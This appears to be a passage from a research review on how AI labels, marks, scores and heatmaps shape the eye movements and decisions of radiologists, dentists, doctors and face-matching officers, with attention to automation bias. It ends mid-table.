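Gaze is also an imperfect guide to what people take in. Wu and Wolfe recount an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched stacks of lung scans for nodules. The last case contained an inserted picture of a gorilla. Twenty radiologists missed it, although their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average. People can take in things without looking directly at them. Radiologists who saw a chest X-ray for a fifth of a second, too briefly to move their eyes, still classified about 70 per cent correctly.

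Asking experts where they looked is much less reliable than recording their eye movements. In an experiment with ordinary scenes, people were no better at remembering where they had looked than at guessing where someone else would have looked. So an officer may believe that she compared both faces when she did not.

### Three ways to miss a finding

Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, who did some of the earliest eye-tracking research in radiology, used fixations to sort missed findings into three kinds. In a search error, the radiologist never looks at the finding. In a recognition error, she looks at it briefly and moves on. In a decision error, she looks at it long enough to suspect something but doesn't report it.

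Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, explain how Kundel and Nodine applied this to nodules on chest X-rays. They classed a miss as a search error if the radiologist had no fixation within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, a recognition error if she looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if she looked for longer. About 30 per cent of the misses were search errors, 25 per cent recognition errors and 45 per cent decision errors.

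Even without a label, the radiologists had looked at about 70 per cent of the nodules they missed. If a label draws experts away from the evidence or makes them stop searching early, it should add mostly search errors, whereas a change in how much evidence they need to reach a decision should add mostly decision errors. Extra recognition errors would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's idea that people can look at the evidence without processing it.

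The 600-millisecond boundary is fairly arbitrary. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of research on searching for multiple targets, criticises a single cut-off because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. The share of misses due to each type of error also varies with the task. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation*, search errors almost disappeared when readers travelled through a three-dimensional model of the bowel, and most of the misses were recognition errors. A label that narrows the search should do less harm in that kind of task than on a mammogram.

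### A narrower search that improved accuracy

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 breast-screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years' experience. The radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, both with and without a commercial AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

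| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |

The area under the curve is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. The changes in this measure, in coverage and in time spent looking at the lesion were statistically reliable, but the other four changes could be due to chance.

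The radiologists looked at about a seventh less of the breast when they had AI, which is the clearest evidence that a label narrows an expert's search. But they don't seem to have spent less time searching. Their readings took 1.4 seconds longer on average, and they spent one second longer looking at the lesion. This suggests that they spent about as long on the rest of the breast but looked at fewer places in it, though the comparison is loose because the reading times include women without cancer.

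Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search. In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Gommers says that low scores probably reassured the radiologists about clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a second, more careful look. The information view predicts this pattern for a label with a good record. It would also explain how coverage and accuracy could move in opposite directions.

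A narrower search should do the most harm when the AI misses a cancer, because the radiologist is then less likely to look where the cancer is. As in the break-even example, gains on the other cancers could easily hide this harm.

The marks did not lead the radiologists to look at the cancer any sooner. The figure captions in RSNA's release compare coverage before and after the radiologists activated the marks, so the marks were probably not visible from the start. If so, the radiologists may often have found the cancer themselves and then used the mark to decide whether to examine it more closely.

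Gommers and colleagues also compared search, recognition and decision errors with and without AI, which should help show why radiologists missed cancers. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, an article summarising the study, reports that error rates were unchanged. But it also reports that coverage was unchanged, which contradicts the study's abstract, so it is weak evidence on error rates.

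### When the AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on cases that the AI got wrong. Ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI and then the same 60 with a commercial AI system six weeks later. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 healthy women.

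| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity, cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, same cases | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Median specificity, healthy women the AI flagged | 21% | 39% |
| Length of a fixation, same cases | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

The median reader found ten of the 14 cancers without AI and five or six with it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues attribute the extra misses to "reduced search effort". In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, written for other radiologists, Pesapane goes further and claims that "the visual search itself contracted".

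The change in gaze looks much too small to support that claim. The fixation rate fell by 6 per cent, or about one fixation fewer in a 30-second reading. If each cancer a reader found depended on a single fixation, and she lost 6 per cent of her fixations at random, her sensitivity would fall from 71 per cent to about 67 per cent, not to 39 per cent.

The readers' total number of fixations could have fallen further if they also spent less time on each case. But their reading time would have had to drop by about 41 per cent for total fixations to fall as steeply as their sensitivity. The radiology press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from AuntMinnie, gives median reading times of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Readers evidently spent time on the marks, but these figures don't compare the same cases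 with and without AI.

Even if the number of fixations changed only a little, it could do great harm if readers moved the rest of their fixations away from the unmarked cancers. The fixation rate can't be used to detect this because it doesn't show where the fixations fell. It is also an ambiguous measure of effort, since someone who studies each spot for longer makes fewer fixations per second. Wu and Wolfe put the normal rate of eye movements at about four per second, so a rate below 0.5 must leave out most fixations, perhaps because it counts only those in certain parts of the image.

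The sources also disagree about which cases had the shorter fixations, though the difference is only a fiftieth of a second. Taib and colleagues' abstract reports them for healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, as does a passage Hall quotes from the full paper. AuntMinnie reports them for the missed cancers. Pesapane likewise writes that readers spent less time looking when there was a cancer, which makes the evidence for a narrower search seem stronger than it is.

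### Stricter readers in the second round

The rise in specificity is hard to explain if readers simply followed the AI. The AI had flagged these 14 healthy women, so following it should have led readers to recall more of them, but the median reader recalled only 61 per cent with AI, compared with 79 per cent without it. Readers seem to have become more reluctant to recall any woman, flagged or not.

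Recall of the healthy women fell by 0.53 on the z scale that signal detection theory uses. By a rough calculation, the same shift on its own would have cut sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71 to about 51 per cent. The other 12 points of the 32-point drop could be due to the missing marks. This split is imprecise because the calculation combines medians from small sets of cases.

The AI may have made the readers stricter in general. It displayed every region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so some marks had low scores. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram with two marks scored at 35 per cent and one at 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did so with AI. The readers may have taken a low score to mean that the AI had examined the region and found little to worry about.

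Practice may also have made the readers stricter, since they all judged the mammograms without AI first. The radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study read in the same order and also became stricter in the second session. If half the readers had started with AI, the researchers could have separated the effect of AI from the effect of the order.

Hall adds that the readers had little experience with AI, that the study used only one company's system, and that the set contained few healthy women whom the AI had correctly cleared. The AI was also wrong on nearly half the cases, so readers might rely more on an accurate system they had used for months.

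### Boxes that widened the search

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found that radiologists searched more widely when boxes marked possible lesions. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. In the first session, boxes marked 96 of these lesions, and 12 of the 60 healthy X-rays also had a box. The radiologists believed that the boxes came from an AI with 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity, but the researchers had placed them to match those figures. At least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same X-rays without boxes.

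When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner than they did without the box, and they looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this pattern as "find fast, verify thoroughly".

The readings with boxes may have taken longer partly because they came first, when the images and the task were less familiar to the radiologists. In Taib and colleagues' study, practice would have had the opposite effect, making the session with AI look faster. Neither design can separate the effect of the label from the effect of session order.

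The coverage figures also measure different things. Gommers and colleagues counted the area within 2.5 degrees of each fixation. Matsumoto and colleagues divided the lungs into small squares and counted those near the path of the gaze, including squares the eyes only crossed between fixations. A radiologist who kept looking back and forth between a box and the rest of the lung could therefore score higher on this measure without searching more carefully.

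One radiologist followed the boxes far more than the other two. Each pair in this table lists the result with boxes, then the result without them.

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reading time, correct box | 14.6 / 10.2 s | 5.2 / 4.4 s | 13.2 / 8.6 s |
| Median share of lungs covered, correct box | 86% / 68% | 53% / 47% | 74% / 62% |
| Lesions found out of 12 with no box on the image | 8 / 7 | 2 / 8 | 7 / 5 |
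| Healthy X-rays cleared out of 12 with a wrong box | 11 / 12 | 2 / 7 | 10 / 12 |

On the 12 lesions without a box, the three radiologists together made 17 correct readings out of 36 with AI and 20 out of 36 without it. The drop came from Radiologist 2, whose accuracy fell from 66.7 to 16.7 per cent. The other two did slightly better with AI.

Radiologist 2's gaze also covered more of the lungs when boxes were shown, at least on images where the box was correct. So wide coverage on correctly marked images does not guarantee that someone will resist a misleading label. Matsumoto and colleagues restricted their main gaze analysis to correct boxes, so it can't show whether Radiologist 2 looked at the ten lesions missed in the session with boxes. Not looking at them would fit the attention and effort views, while looking at each for a long time would fit the decision view.

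Following the boxes still helped Radiologist 2 overall, as the information view would predict. Sensitivity rose from 79.2 to 80.8 per cent and specificity from 63.3 to 81.7 per cent.

### A change in the order of looking

A radiologist can look at the same places with and without AI, but in a different order. Belde, Kapaj and colleagues measured this in *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*. Six trainee radiologists and six experts in chest imaging interpreted 50 chest X-rays before using AI, with AI and again afterwards.

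The researchers divided each image into a grid of 49 squares and recorded the order in which each reader looked at them. They then compared the sequences by counting how many squares they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into another, adjusted for length. For example, turning A-B-C-D into A-C-B-D takes two replacements in a sequence of four, which gives a difference of 0.5. Large differences suggest that a reader has no settled routine.

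The novices' viewing became less systematic with AI and remained so afterwards. The experts' viewing did not change significantly in any condition. Six experts are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

An irregular search isn't necessarily worse. A novice might abandon her routine because she goes straight to a real lesion that the AI has marked, or because she jumps between marks and neglects the rest of the lung. To tell which happened, researchers need to know her accuracy and which areas she skipped, as well as the order of her fixations. It is more troubling that the effect persisted after the AI was removed, when there were no marks to explain it. But the conditions came in a fixed order, so fatigue or familiarity may have contributed.

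### Time spent on the label itself

Experts who spend time looking at a label may not spend less time on the evidence. Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024), in *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, studied dentists who looked for tooth decay on X-rays and could switch AI support on and off. With AI available, the share of time they spent on the surrounding interface rose from 4.94 to 8.4 per cent. The median time they spent on the X-ray also rose, from about 49 to 54 seconds, although this increase could be due to chance.

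The dentists mostly used the AI to check their own reading. On average, they first switched it on 44 per cent of the way through their time on an image and kept it on for about a quarter of that time. They could look at the unmarked X-ray for as long as they liked, so these results may not apply to a label that is always visible.

Doctors may also look at a label more because they distrust it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin as the patient. The doctors examined the patient data and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses and four kinds of explanation, and the doctors could revise their choices. The researchers deliberately made some of the recommendations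 dangerous.

The doctors averaged 962 fixations on the screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself rather than the explanations. The doctors may have been checking whether they had understood a strange recommendation, as the decision view would predict when the label and the evidence conflict.

Nagendran and colleagues found no strong correlation between how much a doctor looked at the AI screen and how far the advice influenced the dose. This counts against a simple version of the attention view, in which a label influences people more the longer they look at it. The study had 19 doctors, so it could have missed a moderate correlation. It also provides little evidence about whether the screen drew attention away from the patient, because the doctors examined the patient and chose a dose before the advice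 appeared.

In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) studied labels that were part of the report itself. Six trainee radiologists and two medical students each read 35 chest X-rays in three ways: writing a report in their own words, filling in a standard template, and correcting a template that AI had already filled in.

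| | Free text | Standard template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an expert panel (κ) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |

κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Most of the time saved came from the template. Adding the AI's answers saved another 12 seconds and made the reports more accurate, but did not significantly change any of the eye-tracking measures. With the AI's answers, readers looked at the X-ray for an average of 3.7 seconds less than with the standard template. The study had only eight readers and used a strict threshold for statistical significance, so it can't rule out a real reduction.

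The standard template wasn't a neutral comparison either. Each finding began at "none" or "normal", so a reader who changed nothing would report a healthy chest. This default could also discourage the reader from looking for problems, even though it isn't an AI's assessment of the patient.

The AI alone scored 0.81, so the readers would have agreed with the expert panel more if they had left its answers unchanged. Whatever they took from the X-rays, they did not simply copy the label, and they overruled enough right answers to lose about half of the possible gain over the standard template.

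### Not looking, or looking without effect

Gommers and colleagues' coverage result is the strongest evidence for a narrower search, and the lower fixation rate that Taib and colleagues found is weak evidence for it. But Matsumoto and colleagues found wider coverage, and the dentists spent no less time on the X-ray when AI was available. These results are compatible if experts use the label to decide where to look and search less only where they consider it reliable. None of these findings shows whether experts who followed a misleading label had looked at the evidence that contradicted it.

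Studies have not yet measured what happens at that particular spot. Researchers could take cancers that the AI misses, record whether each reader looks at them, and compare the three kinds of error with and without AI. Suppose that in 100 readings without AI, readers miss 29 cancers, split among the three kinds of error in Kundel and Nodine's proportions. With AI they miss 61, as Taib and colleagues' medians would suggest. If all 32 extra misses came from one cause, the comparison could show it clearly.

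| Cause of the extra misses | Search errors | Recognition errors | Decision errors | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, for comparison | 9 | 7 | 13 | 29 |
| Readers no longer look at the cancer | 41 | 7 | 13 | 61 |
| They look but don't take it in | 9 | 39 | 13 | 61 |
| They take it in but need more evidence to recall | 9 | 7 | 45 | 61 |

Ten readers and 14 missed cancers would give 140 readings and about 45 extra misses, so even a study the size of Taib and colleagues' could detect a difference this large. Half of the readers would need to start with AI and half without it, so that practice did not distort the comparison.

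Search errors would be easier to identify than recognition or decision errors. A reader who needs more evidence before recalling a woman may dismiss a faint shadow sooner, making a decision error look like a recognition error. A second look could help separate the two. Kundel, Nodine and a colleague showed radiologists the places they had looked at for a long time without reporting anything. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung-cancer detection, a second reading with this kind of feedback improved performance by 16 per cent.

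Researchers could add a similar test after each misleading label. They would hide the label, point to the missed lesion and ask the reader how suspicious it looked and whether she had noticed it before. If she had looked at it and could describe it, the label probably changed her decision. If she had looked at it but didn't remember it, she may not have taken it in, or she may have forgotten it.

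Search errors matter less in passport checks. A more useful measure there would be how often the officer's eyes move between the same features on both faces, such as from an ear in one photograph to the same ear in the other. An officer who looks at only one photograph can't have compared the two, however long she looks at it.

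## Does the prominence of the label matter, or only what it says?

If a large green "same" misleads an officer more than a small grey one, a designer could reduce the harm by making the label less prominent, without withholding information. The attention view gives the best reason to expect prominence to matter. On the other three views, the label's appearance should matter little once the officer has read it.

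### The comparison that would settle it

A proper test would show officers the same verdicts on the same cases in two styles. Half of the officers might see "same" in large green letters between the faces, and the other half in small grey letters below them. The system would have to be equally accurate for both groups, and both groups would have to know the same amount about it. Researchers should also check that the officers with the grey label had read it, because a label they didn't notice couldn't affect their judgment.

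Comparing a label with no label can't separate the effect of prominence from the effect of content, because the label adds both information and a coloured object to the officer's screen. Comparing two labels often has the same problem. Students in Fysh and Bindemann's study did worse with an incorrect "same" label than with an "unresolved" label, but the first was green and the second yellow.

The test would also need far more judgements than most studies of experts collect. Suppose officers miss 45 per cent of wrongly labelled impostors with the grey label and 50 per cent with the green one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 1,600 judgements of wrongly labelled impostors for each label style, even if the judgements were all independent.

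Almost no direct evidence separates the effect of a label's prominence from the effect of its content. The main display experiments with experts don't provide any, and most of them changed the information in the label as well as its appearance. The nearest evidence comes from Moher's two search experiments with lay participants. The first shows that a bright object can shorten a search even when it carries no useful information, but in the second, misplaced circles did harm only where circles were usually right. Neither experiment shows how much a more prominent style adds to the effect of a verdict that people have already read.

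### A word or a score

A label that reads only "same" doesn't show the officer whether the machine's confidence was high or low. If people follow wrong labels because a label without a score looks too definite, adding a confidence score should help them reject those labels.

Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested several kinds of score in their dot-judging task. The aid answered "blue" or "orange" and estimated how strong its evidence was. In the first two experiments, this estimate was a raw value, a confidence rating or a likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio of 13 in favour of blue means that the aid's evidence was 13 times as likely to come from a mostly blue image as from a mostly orange one. A bare verdict from an aid that is right 93 per cent of the time is about equally strong evidence. In the third experiment, the aid gave its level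 of confidence in words, with or without a spatial display.

Performance was similar with every format, and it again matched some of the least efficient models of how people combine their own judgement with an aid's.

These experiments come closest to holding the information constant, because a confidence rating and a likelihood ratio can express the same strength of evidence. But the formats were not designed to differ in prominence, and judging dots takes no professional training. Overall performance could also be similar even if one format led to more errors when the label was misleading. If an aid is wrong 7 per cent of the time, a format that raised the error rate in those cases by 10 percentage points would lower overall accuracy by only 0.7 points.

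The aid's reliability made more difference than its format. In her doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) reports that people came closer to ideal use of the aid as it became less reliable, but only because the ideal was then to give it little weight. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, reports that operators use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

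In a face-matching study with 75 lay participants, Kokje and colleagues found a marginal improvement of 1.1 percentage points when they added a score to the system's verdict. The score still didn't help participants reject wrong verdicts, although most of the system's errors had scores near the cut-off between "match" and "mismatch", where its evidence was weak. Participants who didn't know where the cut-off was might have taken a score just above it as support for a match.

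A score may work better in place of a verdict than beside one. When Mueller and colleagues replaced the verdict with a score, participants were less inclined to answer "match". Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score on its own prompts people to evaluate the faces, while a score next to a verdict makes them more confident in the verdict. Removing the verdict also removes the machine's threshold, so this difference could come from the content of the display rather than its prominence.

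### Colour and position

Face-matching researchers have usually tied colour to the verdict, with green for a match and red for a mismatch, so their results can't separate the effect of the colour from that of the word. Turning a green label grey would make it somewhat less visible, but it would also remove a familiar signal to proceed. A better comparison would keep the label green and change only its size or brightness.

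A rough comparison across experiments hints that prominence may matter little. Howard and colleagues coloured the whole page around each pair of faces, yet their labels moved thresholds no further than Fysh and Bindemann's much smaller labels did in students who were trying to ignore them. The tasks and instructions differed too much for a firm conclusion. A student conference poster, *Effects of Perceptual Separability as Aid Display Format on Operator Reaction Time* (2019), proposed comparing an aid that used colour with one that used width. It predicted faster responses to colour, but its abstract reports no results.

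Evidence from working experts suggests that an item's position in a list affects how they judge it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes a 2012 study by Dror and colleagues of fingerprint examiners who used a database search. The software ranks stored prints by similarity to an unknown print, but the researchers secretly shuffled the list. Examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one.

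The top position was prominent, but it also showed examiners which print the software had ranked as most similar. Some examiners have since proposed routinely removing the scores and shuffling the candidates. If examiners who knew about the shuffling still favoured the top print, position alone would be influencing them.

The 2025 experiment has a related problem. Its 149 lay participants compared a face from a surveillance camera with three candidates, whose confidence scores always appeared in the order 98, 90 and 84. The researchers assigned the faces to these scores at random, yet the average similarity ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.21 for the candidate with 98, 3.58 for the one with 90 and 3.20 for the one with 84. Some of this effect could come from the order.

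### A box around the finding

A verdict on a whole case can mislead radiologists even if it doesn't mark any spot on the image. A press release from RSNA (2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists saw BI-RADS categories (standard grades for how suspicious a mammogram looks) that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the category was wrong.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether adding a box changes the label's effect. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI, but in the other three, "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the top right corner of the X-ray and the experimenter read the verdict aloud. The researchers chose the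 verdicts themselves, made 12 of them wrong and kept them identical across the three sessions.

In one session, the radiologists were told that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another they were told that the hospital would delete them. In the last session, the results again stayed in the file, and a box surrounded the suspicious area whenever the verdict was "Abnormal". The analysis excludes one radiologist, who had not fully believed the cover story.

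| | Cancers missed when the label was wrongly "Normal" (4 cases) | Healthy patients sent for CT when the label was wrongly "Abnormal" (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists followed a wrong "Abnormal" slightly less often when the box made it more conspicuous, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The box also shows the radiologist where to look, so she can see that the spot is harmless. Easier checking may have offset any extra influence from the box's prominence, as the effort view would predict.

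The fall in missed cancers, from 33.0 to 20.7 per cent, was statistically significant (p = 0.04) but is harder to explain. The AI had called the X-rays with these cancers normal, so they carried no box in either session and the screen looked the same. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists mental effort, leaving them more for checking the X-rays without boxes.

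The order of the sessions could also explain the fall. The session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read every X-ray three times, although at least a month passed between sessions. The fall also amounts to only two or three cancers, since five radiologists and four cases give 20 readings per session. The radiologists heard every verdict spoken aloud, so they could hardly have missed the label even without a box.

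The label looked the same and gave the same information about the patient whether the AI result would be kept in the file or deleted. When it would be deleted, radiologists ordered CT for fewer of the healthy patients whom the AI had wrongly labelled abnormal (p = 0.03). They also missed fewer cancers, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The order of the two sessions varied between radiologists, so practice is a less likely explanation here. Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists feel safer agreeing with the AI when the file will show any disagreement.

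This result fits the decision view, since the radiologists seem to have wanted stronger evidence before contradicting a recorded verdict. It also suggests that accountability doesn't always reduce over-reliance. Radiologists have a reason to check the label if they expect to answer for a wrong diagnosis, but expecting to answer for disagreeing with the AI gives them a reason to follow it. The radiologists in the experiment faced no real legal consequences, so the effect could be larger in a hospital.

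Marks and verdicts may also change minds in different ways. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for revising their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, they said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked about as often as they said that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust. The residents may not have known what changed their minds.

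### Choosing what to mark

Software that marks suspicious areas needs a threshold below which it shows nothing. Lowering the threshold produces more marks, but each one is less likely to indicate cancer. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have cancer. With a high threshold, the software marks 70 of the women with cancer and 495 of the healthy women. With a low threshold, it marks 90 of the women with cancer and 2,970 of the healthy women.

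| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a mark | 565 | 3,060 |
| Share of marked women who have cancer | 12% | 3% |
| Cancers without a mark | 30 | 10 |
| Chance of cancer when there is no mark | 1 in 315 | 1 in 694 |

With the low threshold, a mark is weaker evidence of cancer, and the absence of a mark is stronger evidence that there is no cancer. A radiologist who used this information well would therefore search unmarked mammograms less thoroughly. Even if she stopped searching them, she would miss only ten cancers. With the high threshold, 30 cancers have no mark, and she would miss 15 if she found half of them.

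The lower threshold also marks 2,475 more healthy women, and she has to dismiss those marks. If the habit of dismissing marks led her to dismiss five more marked cancers than she would with the high threshold, the lower threshold would lose its advantage. Taib and colleagues, whose system displayed even low-scoring regions, stress that thresholds should be chosen carefully, according to AuntMinnie. But an experiment that compared thresholds would not isolate the effect of prominence, because changing the threshold changes both the number of marks and what they mean.

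### Heatmaps and other explanations

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's output. It is one of the most conspicuous things a designer can add to a scan, so if prominence increased the effect of wrong advice on experts, adding a heatmap should increase it too.

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues found the opposite in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026). Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with an AI's recommended category on a BI-RADS-like scale, and then with the category and a heatmap. At least a month passed between sessions. The researchers secretly moved 30 per cent of the recommendations up or down by one category.

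The researchers counted it as automation bias when a radiologist saw the altered recommendation before deciding and followed it. They counted it as anchoring when a radiologist judged the mammogram first and then changed a correct assessment towards the altered recommendation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the counts for both.

| | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with heatmap |
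|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Anchoring | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The benefit looks smaller after statistical adjustment. The adjusted odds ratio for automation bias was 0.56, which would lower a rate of 36 per cent to about 24 per cent, a fall of a third instead of a half. The session with heatmaps also seems to have come last for everyone, so practice could explain part of the improvement, as in Bernstein and colleagues' study.

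The way the researchers created the errors may have made the heatmaps unusually helpful. They altered the recommended category, but a heatmap comes from the model's processing of the image. Unless they also altered the heatmaps to match, a radiologist might have seen a raised category beside a heatmap that showed nothing suspicious, and concluded that the category was wrong. When an AI actually mistakes harmless tissue for cancer, its heatmap will probably highlight that tissue and so appear to support the mistake.

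The warning in AuntMinnieEurope's headline that AI can "make the error more persuasive" comes from a remark by Pesapane about a confident algorithm, not heatmaps, so it does not contradict the heatmap result. Pesapane and colleagues do accept that heatmaps do not fully solve the problem. According to AuntMinnieEurope, they suggest that radiologists may misread the coloured patterns, give too much weight to the AI's confidence or rely on mental shortcuts under time pressure.

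*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports that clinicians generally rate heatmaps favourably but that the most rigorous studies are less encouraging. In one, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed correctly 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heatmap. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31 per cent were changes for the worse.

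A heatmap can also be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* describes a study that compared four models' heatmaps with the areas radiologists had identified on chest X-rays. The study found that the models were worse at locating disease when they had no diagnostic information. The lead researcher thinks a model may reach a diagnosis first and then use it to place the heatmap. If so, a radiologist who treats the heatmap as separate support for the diagnosis is counting the same evidence twice.

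Written explanations may be easier to check. LMU München's press release *Medizinische Diagnosen* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists diagnosed real cases from scans such as CT and MRI. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with a single AI diagnosis, with a list of possible diagnoses or with a step-by-step explanation. The group with explanations was the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI. Radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often when the AI gave a list. LMU München suggests that a list can seem to cover every possibility.

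The step-by-step explanation took up more of the screen than a single diagnosis, so screen space evidently did not determine how much the AI output misled people. The explanation named features of the image and reasons for ruling out other diseases, which a radiologist could compare with the scan. Because these details were extra information, the experiment only loosely supports the idea that content matters more than prominence.

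### When nothing stands out

The strongest evidence that prominence alone doesn't explain the effect of labels comes from missing labels. When software fails to mark a cancer, a radiologist may be less likely to report it than she would be without the software, even though there is no mark on that part of the screen to catch her eye.

Taib and colleagues' readers missed many more cancers in this situation. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 2004 mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues with a similar result. When computer-aided detection software had failed to mark a cancer, readers who used the software reported the cancer 21 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a separate group who worked without it. Some of the gap could reflect differences in skill between the groups.

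The information view explains this easily, because when a good detector flags nothing, that is evidence of health. Bernstein and colleagues' sham AI called 41 of the 90 X-rays normal, and only four of those patients had cancer, so a "Normal" verdict cut the chance of cancer from 50 per cent to about 10 per cent. The verdict was both printed and spoken, but it would have meant the same if the researchers had left the corner of the X-ray blank and told the radiologists that no label meant "normal".

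Prominence could still matter indirectly. A mark elsewhere on the same image may draw attention away from an unmarked cancer, as the red circles did in the letter searches. Radiologists who see bright marks on other images may also learn to look for marks instead of cancers. To test the second possibility, researchers could make the marks brighter for half of the radiologists and count the cancers each group missed on images with no marks. Both groups would see the same unmarked images, so the images could not explain any difference.

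## Does expertise protect against misleading labels?

A trainee who can't tell whether a shadow on a mammogram is a cancer has little basis for rejecting a "normal" label. A radiologist who has diagnosed hundreds of such cancers can rely on her own reading, so a wrong label should influence her less. But she also works fast, and after thousands of cases in which the software was right, she may trust it more than a newcomer does. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not remove it.

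Both arguments can be right, because how much skill protects a judge depends on how good the machine is. The table applies Robinson and Sorkin's rule for setting thresholds to three hypothetical judges who compare pairs of faces and make the best possible use of the label. It assumes that half of the pairs match, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the machine's errors are unrelated to the judge's.

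| Judge's d′ | Correct without a label | Correct on wrong labels, machine right 75% of the time | Correct on wrong labels, machine right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71% | 33% | under 1% |
| 2 | 84% | 67% | 17% |
| 3 | 93% | 87% | 58% |

The most skilled judge loses little accuracy when a mediocre AI gives a wrong label, but when an excellent AI does, her accuracy falls from 93 to 58 per cent, even though she is using the label sensibly. An expert who resists wrong labels in an experiment where they are common might therefore follow them at work, where they are rare.

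Experts might also resist incorrect labels because they distrust machines in general. According to Medical Economics, highly trained experts, including physicians, have the strongest tendency to override algorithmic advice, even after hearing that it is more accurate. A fair test therefore has to measure experts' accuracy with both correct and incorrect labels.

### Radiologists at three levels of experience

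Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms and showed them BI-RADS categories that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly.

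| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Difference |
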